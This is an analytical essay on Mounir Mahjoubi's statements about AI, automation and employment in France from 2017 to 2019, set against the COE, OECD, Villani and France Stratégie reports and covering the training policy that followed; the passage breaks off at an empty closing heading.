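# Mounir Mahjoubi on AI, automation and the future of work, 2017–2019

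## Mahjoubi's office and the French debate on automation before May 2017

Mounir Mahjoubi, born in Paris in 1984, is a French entrepreneur and politician. He was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior post in the French government, from 17 May 2017 to 27 March 2019, under President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Édouard Philippe. During this time, the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani wrote his report on a French AI strategy, and Mahjoubi answered to parliament on matters including how AI and automation would affect French jobs.

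Club Internet, an internet provider, hired Mahjoubi at 16 and trained him as a network technician, and he became a representative of the CFDT, one of the large French trade unions. In 2010 he co-founded a company that gave farmers and artisans an online platform for selling their produce. He chaired CNNum, the French Digital Council, which advises the government, from February 2016 until January 2017, when he resigned to run the digital side of Macron's presidential campaign. Any link between this background and his later interest in training would be a guess, and what he said in office is better evidence.

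The office was limited. According to an official reply about two secretaries of state appointed in 2014, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a secretary of state is not a minister in the sense of article 22 of the Constitution, acts by delegation from a full minister, and countersigns decrees in the field alongside that minister. Mahjoubi's delegation came at first from the prime minister, an arrangement that Syntec Numérique (2017), the trade body of the digital industry, had asked for during the campaign and called a strong signal. After a reshuffle in 2018, he reported to the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire. A decree of November 2017, reproduced by the DITP (2017), the state's directorate for public-service reform, also gave the minister for digital affairs authority over the directorate that runs government computing. Mahjoubi had a very small staff,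 which he put at five people in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Mounir Mahjoubi, secrétaire d'État chargé du numérique* (2017).

Muriel Pénicaud, the labour minister, was responsible for labour law and vocational training. According to another official reply from the Assemblée nationale, her ministry worked with each industry to identify the jobs and skills it would need. The skills investment plan, the government's large training programme, was part of the same policy. Mahjoubi could make arguments about the future of work and commission studies with colleagues, but he did not control the main policies affecting it.

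### Why one forecast gave 47% and another 9%

Automation can destroy a job or transform it by changing its tasks, the activities that make up the job, such as checking an invoice or calming an angry customer. This distinction was central to the French debate before May 2017 because the forecasts in circulation differed by a factor of five, mostly due to what the forecasters chose to count.

The best guide to those forecasts is *Automatisation, numérisation et emploi*, published in January 2017 by the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (COE), an official advisory council on employment. The council found that economists increasingly agreed that machines replace workers task by task, but disagreed on whether to add up the risk by task or by whole occupation.

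In their 2013 study of the United States, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the share of jobs at risk of automation by occupation. They asked a panel of scientists whether computer-controlled equipment could perform the tasks of each of 70 occupations, and labelled each occupation 1 for yes or 0 for no. According to *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), they labelled only the occupations that the panel was most confident could, or could not, be automated as a whole. They then took nine variables from an American database of occupations to measure three abilities that machines lacked: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They trained an algorithm on the variables and labels for the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted every job in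 an occupation that scored 70% or more as being at high risk over about twenty years. Those jobs made up 47% of American employment.

The forecast depends heavily on the 70 labels. The panel judged 37 of them automatable, as *More than programming?* (2023) points out, so the algorithm unsurprisingly put about half of the full list at risk. A more cautious panel would probably have produced a more cautious forecast. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), which repeated the exercise with Austrian experts to find out why such forecasts differ so widely, attributes the differences mainly to the choice of statistical model.

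The COE's more basic objection was that counting by occupation assumes that everybody with the same job title does the same work in the same proportions, and that every job in an occupation disappears once the occupation passes the risk threshold. The fifteen largest at-risk occupations, which included shop assistants, cashiers and office clerks, held about 23% of American jobs. If 47% of jobs were to vanish in this way, the United States would have no cashiers left within twenty years. Frey told the council at a hearing in October 2016 that the study identified possible risks, not an inevitable outcome. The consultancy Roland Berger had applied the same method to France in 2014, using probabilities shaped by American conditions, and arrived at 42%.

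Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn responded to Frey and Osborne in a 2016 study for the OECD. They started from the same probabilities and kept the 70% threshold for high risk, but looked at individual workers. They used an OECD survey of adult skills, which asked people what they did at work, to estimate how those activities related to the risk of automation. Selling and working with the hands were associated with higher risk, while training colleagues, giving presentations and planning other people's work were associated with lower risk. By this method, 9% of jobs were at high risk in the United States, in France, and on average across 21 OECD countries.

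An invented example shows what happened to the other jobs. If a hundred bookkeepers work in an occupation that scores above 70%, counting by occupation puts all of them at risk. If the survey finds that eighty of them also train juniors and present the accounts to managers, those eighty fall below 70% and only twenty remain in the count. Both counts make the same assumptions about what software can do. The eighty will still lose part of their work to software but will keep their jobs, so those jobs belong in the transformation category.

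The COE preferred the task approach, which seems right because people with the same job title do different things. But the 9% estimate is less independent of the 47% estimate than it looks, because both rely on the same 70 labels.

### The French estimates

France Stratégie, the French government's forecasting and policy-analysis body, published its own estimate in 2016. Nicolas Le Ru's *L'effet de l'automatisation sur l'emploi* put the share of salaried jobs that machines could take over at 15%. Le Ru used a national survey of working conditions, in particular two questions on whether customers' demands set the pace of the work and whether the worker applied instructions strictly. The number of jobs that were hard to automate had risen by more than 30% since 1998. France Stratégie attributed this partly to the growth of services but mainly to a shift within occupations towards the tasks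 that machines do worst. This shift is transformation in the sense above, measured from past data rather than forecast.

For its January 2017 report, the COE used the 2013 wave of the same survey but drew on 12 to 17 questions. It gave each employee's job a score from 0 to 1. A job scored high if it left little room for flexibility or adaptation, required little problem-solving and involved little contact with the public. For manual jobs, a lack of precision work also raised the score. Fewer than 10% of jobs scored above 0.7, and the council called these "exposed". Nearly 50% scored between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, and the council said their content was likely to change.

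These two figures, under a tenth and about a half, became the standard French answer to the 47%, but they are rough estimates. The index is not a probability, and the council wrote that no score marks the point at which a machine can take over a job, so it gave orders of magnitude. The survey recorded what employees said about their own work and captured manual skill badly, which may be why hairdressers and farmers are among the overrepresented occupations. Cleaners alone made up about a fifth of all exposed jobs, some 320,000 posts. A later official reply from the Assemblée nationale repeated the figure of about a half but put the share of jobs under threat of disappearing at 10 to 20%, the upper end of which is more than twice the council's figure.

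All these studies measured what machines could do, but employers do not automate everything they can. The COE gave the example of self-service tills, which could in principle have replaced a great many cashiers. The number of cashiers in France had fallen by only about 10% since shops introduced them. Cost, regulation and customers' habits all slow automation, and none of the estimates included the new jobs that technology might create. The estimates could also have been too low, because the forecasters treated the limits of the machines of 2013 to 2016 as fixed. The COE recalled that ten years earlier most people had thought the self-driving car practically impossible.

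### The March 2017 report by France Stratégie and CNNum

Two months after the COE, France Stratégie and CNNum published a joint report for the AI strategy that the outgoing government of François Hollande presented on 21 March. Mahjoubi had left CNNum on 19 January and is not listed among the working group's members or the people it interviewed, so the views in the report are not his.

Hindi and Janin (2017), in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, complained that the fear of mass job loss had come to "monopolise the debate". Rand Hindi, an entrepreneur and CNNum member, and Lionel Janin of France Stratégie led the group behind the report. In their view, the fear made people passive, as if nothing they did could change how AI would affect them. It also obscured other issues: gains in productivity and service quality, France's growing dependence on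 American and Asian platforms, how AI would change daily working life, and the lack of anyone in charge of managing the change.

They forecast "transformations of work much more than job cuts", and relied on the COE for figures. They also argued that people and machines can do better together than apart. In a 2016 competition to detect metastatic cancer, the software alone had an error rate of 7.5% and the human alone 3.5%, but together their error rate was 0.5%. When the combination works better than either alone, an employer has reason to keep the worker and buy the software. However, this was one competition in one field, and the advantage of combining the two could disappear as the software improves.

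The most useful passage in the report is about call centres. In one scenario, AI handles the simplest 80% of calls, and operators concentrate on the difficult 20%, with good search tools and a chance to develop their skills with customers. In the other, AI listens to the customer and writes replies for the operator to read aloud. Hindi and Janin use the example to show that the same technology can make a job better or much worse, depending on how the employer organises the work. But they did not say how many operators the first call centre would still need. Unless the number of calls grows enormously, or the hard calls take very much longer than the easy ones, it must need far fewer than before. A debate about whether AI transforms jobs or destroys them will tend to miss that it can improve one operator's job while eliminating a colleague's.

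Hindi and Janin wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss the possibility of a permanent fall in the number of jobs, and that the job losses pessimists predicted could follow if France failed to prepare. They mainly recommended training throughout working life. They wanted more hours of training relative to hours of work, more general skills such as adaptability and creativity, a larger role for universities, and preventive courses aimed first at the occupations most exposed to automation. They took no position on a universal income or a tax on robots.

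### The robot tax

Those two ideas were then at the centre of a presidential campaign. Both respond to a problem that arises from how France pays for its welfare state. Pensions and health insurance depend heavily on contributions levied on wages, so if a firm replaces an employee with a machine, its profits may rise while its contributions fall.

In May 2016, Jacques Krabal, a deputy from the Radical group, cited the OECD's 9% and asked Macron, then economy minister, whether it was urgent to consider a special tax on robots or on what they produce. The exchange is in the Assemblée nationale's *Conséquences de la robotisation sur le système d'assurance sociale et l'emploi*. Macron replied that in the 1990s France had installed a fifth as many robots as Germany and half as many as northern Italy, and had not saved its jobs by doing so. He said the robot was "not the enemy of employment" but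 one of the instruments of its transformation. He conceded that digital technology threatened jobs in the middle of the skill range, which had historically paid for the social model, and he wanted both a broader base for taxes and contributions and an ambitious training policy. He neither accepted nor explicitly rejected the tax. His comparison with Germany is suggestive at best, since the two economies differed in many ways besides their stock of robots.

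Benoît Hamon made the idea a campaign promise. He won the Socialist nomination on 29 January 2017, as The Stranger's *Taxing Robots Will Solve All of Our Problems* (2017) reported. Macron had replied to Krabal eight months earlier, so he was not responding to Hamon. *Le programme numérique du Parti socialiste* (2017), a list of Hamon's digital proposals by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, includes a tax on the wealth robots create, to fund social protection and in particular a universal income. It also includes a right for employee representatives in companies with more than 2,000 staff to veto major decisions on robotisation.

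Hamon's proposed robot tax would apply social contributions to "the whole of the added value and not just on the work", as Digital Watch's *In France, presidential candidate proposes taxation for robots* quotes him in translation. Value added is roughly what a firm earns beyond the cost of its supplies, so it covers profits as well as wages. The tax office would not have to define a robot, but the levy would also fall on profitable firms that had automated nothing.

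In his answers to Renaissance Numérique's *Questionnaire relatif aux propositions numériques des candidats à la présidentielle* (2017), Hamon said the universal income would start with the young and reach everybody later. He accepted that digital technology was destroying jobs but denied that the end of human work was inevitable, and he proposed an industrial programme to match Germany's. Supporters of a universal income could point to cases like that of the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual, which was laying off 34 people after buying an AI system for €1.6 million (La Vie des idées, 2017). Opponents criticised the cost. Burleigh (2017), in *The Robot Tax*, objected that the promised €750 a month would be extremely expensive and still leave people well below the poverty line. No statement by Mahjoubi on either proposal has come to light, although he was running Macron's digital campaign at the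 time.

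## What Mahjoubi said about jobs and training from May 2017 to February 2018

Mahjoubi set out his views on work in three parliamentary sessions in the autumn of 2017. On 27 September he appeared before the Assemblée nationale's committee on culture and education. On 25 October he spoke for the government in a Senate debate on AI, then appeared before the Assemblée's economic affairs committee. He talked mostly about a shortage of trained people in the two committees, and said in the Senate that some jobs were bound to disappear.

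### The 80,000 unfilled posts

In September, the deputy Maud Petit raised the subject by citing a second COE report, on skills, which the council had published a week earlier. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2017), she puts the council's estimate at 80,000 unfilled digital posts by 2020 and asks how the government will adapt training for students and people already at work.

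The COE's January report had estimated how many jobs machines might take or change. The 80,000 figure is about a different problem, employers who cannot find staff, and training is the obvious answer. Mahjoubi agreed with Petit and added that employers across Europe had such vacancies at every level, from technicians with a year or two of study after school to advanced researchers.

Mahjoubi wanted more digital content in vocational courses outside computing. Until very recently, he said, many two-year vocational diplomas, notably the commercial ones, had included no digital training or assessment. Their graduates joined small firms without knowing how to sell online, so the firms gained nothing from hiring somebody young.

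He also wanted more specialist courses. He thought French engineers were among the best, but that France had to train more of them and keep them in the country. Digital expertise goes out of date very fast. Mahjoubi's own had done so, and he called this a very pleasant state to be in because it forces people to keep reinventing themselves.

That was partly why he believed in the Grande École du Numérique, a public label that the previous government had created for short digital courses. The courses accepted people regardless of their earlier schooling, relied on their motivation, and lasted between four months and two years. Each prepared them for a digital trade with local vacancies. The courses varied a good deal, and Mahjoubi thought they needed more unity.

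For adults, he pointed to the skills investment plan, worth nearly €15 billion, which he called a "skills shock". He hoped that a large part of it would go to digital training. Some people would need the full set of skills for a digital trade. His example was banking, which he said people would soon practise in a radically different way, though he did not say how many employees banks would then need. Everybody else would need a basic minimum, enough to "survive in the digital world".

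A month later, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2017), he described students of the Grande École du Numérique who were 16 or 45, and who had been thrown out of school or were changing careers for the second time. He said more than 90% of trainees found work, and those who didn't usually had a reason other than a lack of vacancies. He thought employers had been wrong for years to recruit only coders and engineers. Protecting three million small firms from cyberattacks, for instance, would take technicians and assistant technicians all over the country, he said, and a course could train an assistant in six months to two years.

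He and Pénicaud had therefore asked companies how many people they would hire in certain digital trades. The state would create extra training places from early 2018, provided the companies took on the trainees, first for work placements and then as employees.

### The basic minimum

Mahjoubi told the culture committee that 13 million people in France did not use the internet or were uneasy with it. He was especially concerned about workers aged 45 to 65, who could have spent the first part of their careers without any digital training. Unless they had had a child at home in the past ten years, he said, they could easily have missed digital technology altogether. They were at a real disadvantage every day next to more agile colleagues.

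In October he gave the same figure, 13 million or about 20% of the population, for people who did not know how to use digital tools even when they had access to them. That is a narrower group than people who are uneasy with the tools, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. He said three quarters of them could manage alone after a few dozen hours of help, but the rest, about 5% of the population, never would, and public services would always have to receive them in person. He attributed this split to experts in digital inclusion and "humbly" counted himself among them.

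These figures mostly concern dealing with the state online, and Mahjoubi's ideas about public employment were part of the same policy. The government wanted every administrative procedure to be available online by 2022. In September, he argued that civil servants would no longer have to do certain repetitive tasks and could give more time to the people who needed them. In October, he gave the example of disabled people applying for an allowance on paper, whose forms an official has to type into a computer. Two départements were trying out online entry, which had cut the processing time by two to three weeks.

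Officials who no longer have to do the typing still have a job, at least if the state keeps them on. But Mahjoubi also said that the purpose of going digital was to spend less while producing more value. A government can use each hour it saves to give people more attention or to employ fewer staff, but not both. Marie-George Buffet, a Communist deputy, told him in September that online booking at the prefectures now led to appointments six months away, and said this raised the question of how many civil servants there were. He did not address that question in his reply.

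### Whether jobs would disappear

Mahjoubi told the culture committee that public services might use AI in schools, the courts and everyday policing. He also raised ethical questions about whether a machine should make administrative decisions, act on a battlefield without human control, or diagnose health risks. Villani was to look into these questions. On employment, Mahjoubi said that some 80 fast-growing start-ups had created nearly 6,000 jobs, but he gave no forecast of job losses.

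Mahjoubi warned the economic affairs committee that too little technology would put jobs at risk. France's three million or so small and medium-sized firms accounted for half of all jobs, and for 80% of those outside the big cities. He said all those jobs would be at risk if the firms failed to go digital. He also said that simple first steps, such as putting a catalogue online, could raise a firm's turnover by 20%, 30% or even 40%. This is plausible for a single shop, but the effect on overall employment is less clear, because part of the shop's new turnover would come from neighbouring shops.

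Mahjoubi dealt with AI and employment together only in the Senate debate. According to the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2017), he said nobody could be certain of any of the figures in circulation, whether 10%, 50% or 100%, for the jobs that machines would transform or replace. He and Pénicaud had asked France Stratégie to sketch scenarios instead. He then addressed whether jobs would be destroyed or transformed more directly than anywhere else that autumn. He said it was certain that existing jobs would be transformed, that some were "destined to disappear" and that others would be created, with only the numbers and timing still open.

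Two senators pressed him on the consequences. Joël Labbé expected self-driving vehicles to replace several million lorry, taxi and bus drivers and create only a few hundred thousand highly skilled jobs. He asked how France would share the wealth that AI created and pay for the care jobs that an ageing population needed. Mahjoubi replied in general terms that European innovation balanced "performance and humanity", and put off discussing the effects until later in the debate.

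Fabien Gay then cited the COE's estimates and the March report by France Stratégie and CNNum, and asked whether Mahjoubi would agree to use AI to free employees from repetitive work and shorten their hours. Mahjoubi did not want to commit himself to the report's figures, though he said CNNum had delivered it while he was chairman. He had in fact left two months before it was delivered. He said the important question was whether society could absorb the shock and keep its social model, in which everybody shares the risk of illness and unemployment.

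He then asked what that model would mean if there were perhaps "not enough jobs for everyone" and if 50 to 100% of jobs might be transformed in a very short time. He presented this as a hypothesis rather than a prediction, but it goes well beyond the COE's estimates. He said that everyone would have to retrain over the next five, ten or fifteen years, and that people might spend months or even years out of work and would still need to be able to live decently during that time.

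His conclusion was fairly modest. Macron's side had decided during the campaign that it was not the time to discuss a universal income, and Mahjoubi told the Senate that the question still did not arise. For him, the immediate tasks were skills and an unemployment benefit that would cover people whatever their status, including entrepreneurs and employees who resign. He called these reforms and the €15 billion for training the first bricks of France's social preparation. If the change takes fifteen years, starting with these makes sense, because better benefits and training are useful however many jobs disappear. If there were too few jobs for everyone, training could change who got them but would not by itself create the missing jobs.

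Throughout that autumn Mahjoubi repeated the phrase "nous n'avons rien à subir", meaning roughly that France did not have to let the change happen to it. In September he applied it to the ethics of AI and to pupils, who he said should understand where a message goes when they post it. In the Senate he applied it to employment, saying that the important thing was to control the pace of change and that politicians were responsible for doing so. He said they could do this through people's skills and their level of technology.

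Skills can help people keep up with the pace but not control it. To control the pace, a government would have to influence how fast firms adopt the technology, and on the same afternoon Mahjoubi was urging small firms to adopt it faster. The phrase works better as a call to action than as a description of what the government could do. Mahjoubi himself departed from it in his answer to Gay, when he used the same verb to speak of "the changes that we are going to undergo".

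### Could retraining do what he asked of it?

Mahjoubi was relying on people to move from disappearing jobs into ones employers could not fill, or to learn enough to stay in the jobs they had. The COE's January figures for cleaners imply about 1.6 million exposed jobs in total. The 80,000 unfilled digital posts could therefore take in only one in twenty of the workers in exposed jobs, even if no one else filled those posts.

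The comparison is a little unfair, since an exposed job is not necessarily lost and few of these workers would have needed a new job by 2020. Mahjoubi also told the Senate that France had to train several hundred thousand technicians, which would help much more, though he gave neither a source nor a date for the figure. Some people who lose their jobs could also find work outside the digital sector, such as Labbé's care jobs.

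It is harder to say who could make the move. The technicians Mahjoubi wanted would look after networks and act as go-betweens for employees, customers and technology, so they would spend much of the day solving problems and talking to people. Exposed jobs involve little of either, by the COE's scoring. Someone in a routine job may still be good at both, though a shop assistant has had much more practice with customers than a night cleaner has.

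The 90% success rate does not show how much the courses helped. The Grande École du Numérique drew people who wanted to enter a digital trade and trained them for nearby vacancies, and many of them might have found work without it. Mahjoubi did not compare the trainees with similar people who had not taken the courses, which would be necessary to measure their effect. The rate also may not apply to people unlike the trainees, such as a 55-year-old cashier who has just lost her job and has no particular interest in networks.

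People without qualifications were also already at a disadvantage. After an inquiry it finished at the end of 2017, the Cour des comptes, the state's audit court, told the Assemblée nationale's finance committee that they are unemployed more often and for longer than others, which makes it still harder for them to find work.

Mahjoubi told the Senate how long each kind of training would take. Basic digital skills would take 15 to 40 hours. Employees who could already use a computer well, and whose jobs were becoming partly digital, would need a few months. Technicians would need six months to two years, and he admitted that the French training system was "not ready" to train them.

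In the same debate he called the past 25 years of digital technology a rough draft of the next three years. If he had been right, France would have had time to put little more than one group of technicians through a two-year course before the change came. The plan looks much more feasible over the five to fifteen years he mentioned to Gay. But his remark about expertise going out of date makes it look less feasible, because many people would have to retrain more than once. He had enjoyed retraining, but he had started as a network technician at 16.

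His case is strongest for employees whose tasks are changing and who already have most of the skills they need, and weakest for the people the COE considered most exposed, who would have the most to learn. The appeal to employers was well designed because it tied new training places to actual jobs.

### What became of the skills investment plan

The plan was meant mainly for people with few qualifications who were already out of work. The worker Mahjoubi had described in September, a 50-year-old who still had a job but struggled with its software, was not its main target. The Ministère du Travail's *Le Plan d'investissement dans les compétences*, a mid-term review, gives the plan's first aim as training two million jobseekers with few or no qualifications and young people far from the labour market. The digital and ecological transitions come under the second aim, meeting employers' needs.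 None of the plan's three aims sets a share for digital courses, which Mahjoubi had hoped for.

This choice was defensible, given how badly unqualified people fare. It also means the plan was never a proper test of his argument, which was largely about preparing people before they lost their jobs.

In 2018 the government put €665 million into 149,000 additional courses, according to a budget report by the Assemblée nationale. That comes to about €4,500 a course, although France compétences (2026), the national agency for vocational training, points out that overlapping funders and varying accounting rules make unit costs hard to establish.

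The government planned to run the programme from 2018 to 2022 and later extended it through 2023, according to *Rapport final du comité scientifique de l'évaluation du Plan d'investissement* (Arbeláez Ayala, Bucher and colleagues, 2025). Over those six years the state devoted €13.86 billion to training jobseekers, according to *Évaluation du déploiement du Plan d'investissement dans les compétences à l'échelle régionale* (2024), a study by Dares, the labour ministry's statistics department. The original promise of nearly €15 billion over five years worked out to about €3 billion a year. If the two totals cover the same spending, the actual figure was about €2.3 billion a year.

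The results seem to have been mixed. Insee, the national statistics office, concludes in *Plan d'investissement dans les compétences* (2025) that the plan was complicated to run, with measures at several territorial levels, but that it began to change the training system.

A new cycle of the plan began in 2024, with less money. Jobseekers started 1.139 million courses that year, about 16% fewer than the 1.349 million they started in 2022. France compétences links the sharp fall in courses paid for by the regions and the employment service in 2024 to cuts in the plan's budget. Excluding courses that jobseekers paid for from their personal training accounts without help from the employment service, entries in 2024 were the lowest since the Covid crisis. These figures count course starts, so they don't show how many people found work afterwards or left an occupation that machines were taking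 over.

The personal accounts, which people use to choose and pay for their own courses, made up for part of the cuts. They have been jobseekers' main route into training since 2021, and France compétences notes that the courses are shorter than those other funders pay for. Short courses may be enough for Mahjoubi's basic minimum of 15 to 40 hours, but they are a poor substitute for the six months to two years of training he thought a technician needed.

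## March 2018: the Villani report's labour chapter and the study Mahjoubi commissioned

Both reports that the government had ordered in 2017 came out at the end of March 2018. Prime Minister Philippe had given Villani a broad mission on AI strategy, covering research, industry, data, ecology and ethics as well as work. In his foreword, Villani (2018) says he had Mahjoubi's "full support" in setting the mission's initial direction. Four of the six people on his team came from CNNum, Mahjoubi's former council.

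Mahjoubi and Pénicaud had asked France Stratégie for a separate study focused only on AI and work. The agency delivered it on 29 March, according to a France Stratégie fact sheet (2018). Villani presented his own report the same day at the Collège de France, where Macron closed the event by setting out the national AI strategy.

Mahjoubi's support for Villani concerned the mission's starting point and came months before the report existed. The France Stratégie study carries a notice that its opinions are those of its authors and are not meant to reflect the government's position. So neither report can be taken as a statement of Mahjoubi's own views.

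### Villani's labour chapter

Villani lists the familiar forecasts, from Frey and Osborne's 47% to the COE's 10%, and concludes that the change would be large enough under any of them to need a collective response. He also says the COE found that another 50% of jobs could be more than half automated, but the COE's index did not measure what share of each job a machine could do.

His argument doesn't depend on the number, though. On 5 April he told a parliamentary hearing that work was the "vaguest" part of his report, because economists start from different assumptions and reach different conclusions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018).

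He rejects two reactions to this uncertainty. One is to trust that new jobs will appear and the market will move people into them, even though past transitions have often caused great hardship. The other is to predict catastrophe, which he thinks often serves hidden interests. He is fairly sure that machines will be able to do a great many tasks and that people with few qualifications will suffer most. How people and machines will share the work is still open, and policy can influence it.

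Villani wants what he calls "complémentarité capacitante", in which working with the machine develops a person's abilities. He contrasts this with the warehouses of large retailers, where automation can leave employees only following a machine's instructions. Hindi and Janin had made much the same contrast a year earlier with their two call centres. Villani adds that firms left to themselves will not always choose the better arrangement, so he wants the state and the unions to have a say.

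Villani's first proposal is a permanent public "lab" for the transformation of work. France already had plenty of forecasts, but he thought they started lively debates without much changing the vocational training system, which cost €32 billion a year. The lab would publish annual studies of which tasks and occupations were most exposed to automation, and would have money to act on the findings. The state, unions and local authorities would run it together.

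The lab's trials would be for people who still had a job. French training policy relied on employees to manage their own careers, and Villani points out that they are not equally able to do so. Under his plan, the free careers advice service would contact people in exposed occupations without waiting for them to ask. An existing long training leave would become a "conversion leave" for a list of at-risk occupations. Colleges would call former students back for more training if machines were about to take over the skills their courses had taught.

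To pay for this, he wanted the lab to control part of the skills investment plan, which did not then cover career changes by people who already had jobs.

The list of at-risk occupations would be hard to draw up because it would have to rely on the kind of index the COE had warned was only approximate. A cashier whose job was safe would qualify for the leave, and a bookkeeper likely to lose work to automation might be left out. Still, offering some people training they don't need seems a smaller mistake than waiting until those who do need it are unemployed.

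On working conditions, Villani proposes an index of good complementarity, which unions, researchers and the state would define together for companies to use. French law already required firms to negotiate regularly with unions over quality of life at work, and firms with at least 300 employees also had to negotiate regularly over how jobs and careers would develop. He would add new technology to both negotiations. He cites a European survey in which reorganisation was the leading cause of stress at work, and says employees tend to suffer less from it when they take part in the decisions.

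He also wants new legislation, though he does not say what it should forbid. His reason is that labour law was written for factories and offers little to someone who takes every instruction from a machine or can only talk to colleagues through one.

### Who should pay for retraining

The most original part of the chapter is about funding for vocational training, which French firms pay for in proportion to their wage bill. Villani imagines a start-up with 500 employees that sells self-driving software to an old French carmaker with tens of thousands. Software made up 40% of the value added in a car at the time, and he thought the share could reach 70% within ten years. The start-up would take a growing part of the profit, while the carmaker would have to retrain the workers whose skills the software had made obsolete.

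He has three objections to dealing with this through a tax. It would discourage the AI development that France was trying to promote. Nobody could define a robot or an algorithm well enough to stop firms from avoiding the tax. The tax would also fall on the carmaker that automates, even if the software company had captured all the gains.

These are good objections to a tax on machines, but they are weaker against Hamon's levy on value added, which would also apply to the start-up's profits if the company paid its taxes in France.

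Villani's alternative is a negotiation among all the firms and workers that contribute to a product. The International Labour Organization or existing sectoral bargaining committees would organise one or two trials. The aim would be to find ways to fund training without tying the funding to the wage bill, and to include the people who prepare data for AI systems on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The diagnosis is convincing, but it's hard to see why the start-up would agree to pay, since Villani gives the negotiators no way to compel it.

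The chapter ends with education. Villani wants France to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. Existing maths and computing courses would shift towards AI, and universities would offer double degrees combining it with subjects such as medicine or law. He also sees an unmet need for people with about three years of higher education who could install and adapt AI systems without being researchers. All this would take extra public money, but he does not say how much.

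For everyone else, he recommends general reasoning, social skills and above all creativity. He warns against designing courses too closely around current vacancies, because a machine may be able to do the job within a few years of the student learning it.

### The France Stratégie study

In *Intelligence artificielle et travail* (2018), Salima Benhamou and Lionel Janin of France Stratégie ask whether AI is an abrupt break that will transform work brutally, or the next stage of a digital change that began decades ago. Janin had co-led the March 2017 report with Hindi.

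The study Mahjoubi commissioned covered three sectors, transport, retail banking and health, instead of producing another national estimate. It drew on interviews with employers, officials, researchers and all five of the large union confederations. For each sector, it described what AI could already do or would probably soon do, then examined what might speed up or slow its use: the available data, the age of the workforce, regulation, public acceptance and skills.

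Benhamou and Janin then compared two scenarios. In the gradual one, existing firms adopt AI as they adopted earlier software, and have time to retrain their staff. In the other, new companies exploit AI first and the established firms have to adapt in a hurry. They call both scenarios deliberately extreme, and mainly advise everyone concerned to "be ready".

The scenarios vary the speed at which AI spreads through the economy but not the pace of technical progress. Benhamou and Janin assumed that the decisive advance had come around 2010 and that progress would continue on trend, and they looked about five years ahead, or ten for transport. This kept the exercise manageable but left out one of the main ways a gradual change could become abrupt. They concede in their recommendations that a break could occur if AI advances faster than expected.

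They took the possibility of abrupt change most seriously in transport, where about 800,000 people in France worked as drivers. Labour made up 35 to 45% of costs in European road haulage and competition was fierce, so firms would have every reason to adopt self-driving lorries once they were safe and legal. At first, lorries might drive themselves in convoys on motorways while the drivers on board rested. Later, local drivers might bring the lorries to the motorway and collect them at the exit for the final delivery. There would then be fewer long-distance drivers and more local ones, with shorter trips and better conditions.

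Trains and trams would change more slowly, since public operators could plan around retirements, as they had when they automated metro lines. Benhamou and Janin think the occupation of driver will probably disappear in the long run. Their answer is much fuller than the one Mahjoubi gave Labbé, who had asked him about drivers in the Senate the previous October.

They expected health care to change gradually. Software could read routine scans and heart traces, leaving radiologists and cardiologists with the difficult cases and letting nurses or technicians do more. But the French health system had been slow to adopt far simpler technology. Remote consultations made up 0.3% of the total in 2015, and fewer than 1% of the population had a shared electronic medical record twelve years after its launch.

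### Banking

Mahjoubi had told deputies in September 2017 that people would soon bank in a radically different way. Benhamou and Janin examined what that might mean for bank staff. The banks in the main trade association employed 198,000 people, about half of them in sales. Some 35,000 were advisers to individual customers.

The most important technology was the chatbot, which banks trained on thousands of past customer conversations. Orange Bank, which opened in November 2017, used one to filter customer service requests. The chatbot recognised about 80% of them but could not always give a useful answer, so human agents still handled roughly half of all requests.

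Benhamou and Janin expected this to reduce the number of agents and make their work harder. The requests that still reached agents were presumably the slow ones, so the amount of work would fall by less than half, but it would still fall unless a service open day and night attracted many more requests. People in the sector also warned that the simple tasks had been restful, and that a day of only difficult cases would be more tiring. Employees who got their information from an application instead of a colleague could also become isolated.

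The outcome for advisers depended on the banks. AI could prepare loan applications, keep track of changing regulations and flag possible fraud. A bank could use the time saved to give its advisers more responsibility, letting them spend more of the day recommending investments or sources of credit. It could also move more of the service online, or even offer a cheap account whose holders would pay extra to speak to a human. Customers were already moving online for simple operations, with 77% checking their balance on the bank's website and 15% in a branch, but they still preferred a person for complicated matters.

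Benhamou and Janin thought banks would most likely change gradually. Heavy regulation kept new competitors out, and many financial start-ups seemed to want an established bank to buy them. Banks had retrained their staff in each of several waves of computerisation without massive job losses. Many employees were about to retire, which would make it easier to reorganise. An abrupt change would require a combination of weak regulation, a new service that customers adopted en masse, and incumbents that failed to anticipate it.

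A gradual change can still destroy jobs without anyone being dismissed. If a bank does not replace an adviser who retires, a younger person cannot take the post. Employment in these banks had been falling since 2012 or 2013, by 1.5% in 2014 and 0.6% in 2016. The number of technicians was falling by nearly 5% a year, while the number of managers grew. Benhamou and Janin expected AI to reinforce the decline in branch advisers. Their forecast is good news for existing bank staff but less good for people hoping to join a bank, especially those without a degree.

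### What the study concluded and recommended

Across the three sectors, Benhamou and Janin found AI more likely to transform occupations than to automate them, and they thought a radical transformation of work on a massive scale was "not very credible". The outcome would depend on how employers organised work and shared productivity gains. In its fact sheet, France Stratégie adds that cost, regulation, social acceptability, education and the economic context would affect how far AI spread.

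The first recommendation was for each industry to study its own exposure, and for an existing network of labour-market bodies to share the methods and results. Fewer than 15% of French companies said they took steps such as comparing the skills they needed with those their staff had, so small firms would also get help from local advice services.

The second was training. France needed a small number of specialists to build AI, and it needed everyone else to understand the tools well enough to question their recommendations. Benhamou and Janin supported the Grande École du Numérique, but said that such courses would not lead to very many jobs.

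Their third recommendation, for sectors where change could be abrupt, was to divide diplomas into blocks of skills, so that someone whose occupation was changing could study one new module without repeating the whole qualification. This could work well for a bank adviser. It would do less for a lorry driver whose occupation had vanished, which is the case they consider most dangerous. Benhamou and Janin admit that they have nothing new to recommend there beyond continuing to protect individuals rather than jobs.

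### Mahjoubi and Villani compared

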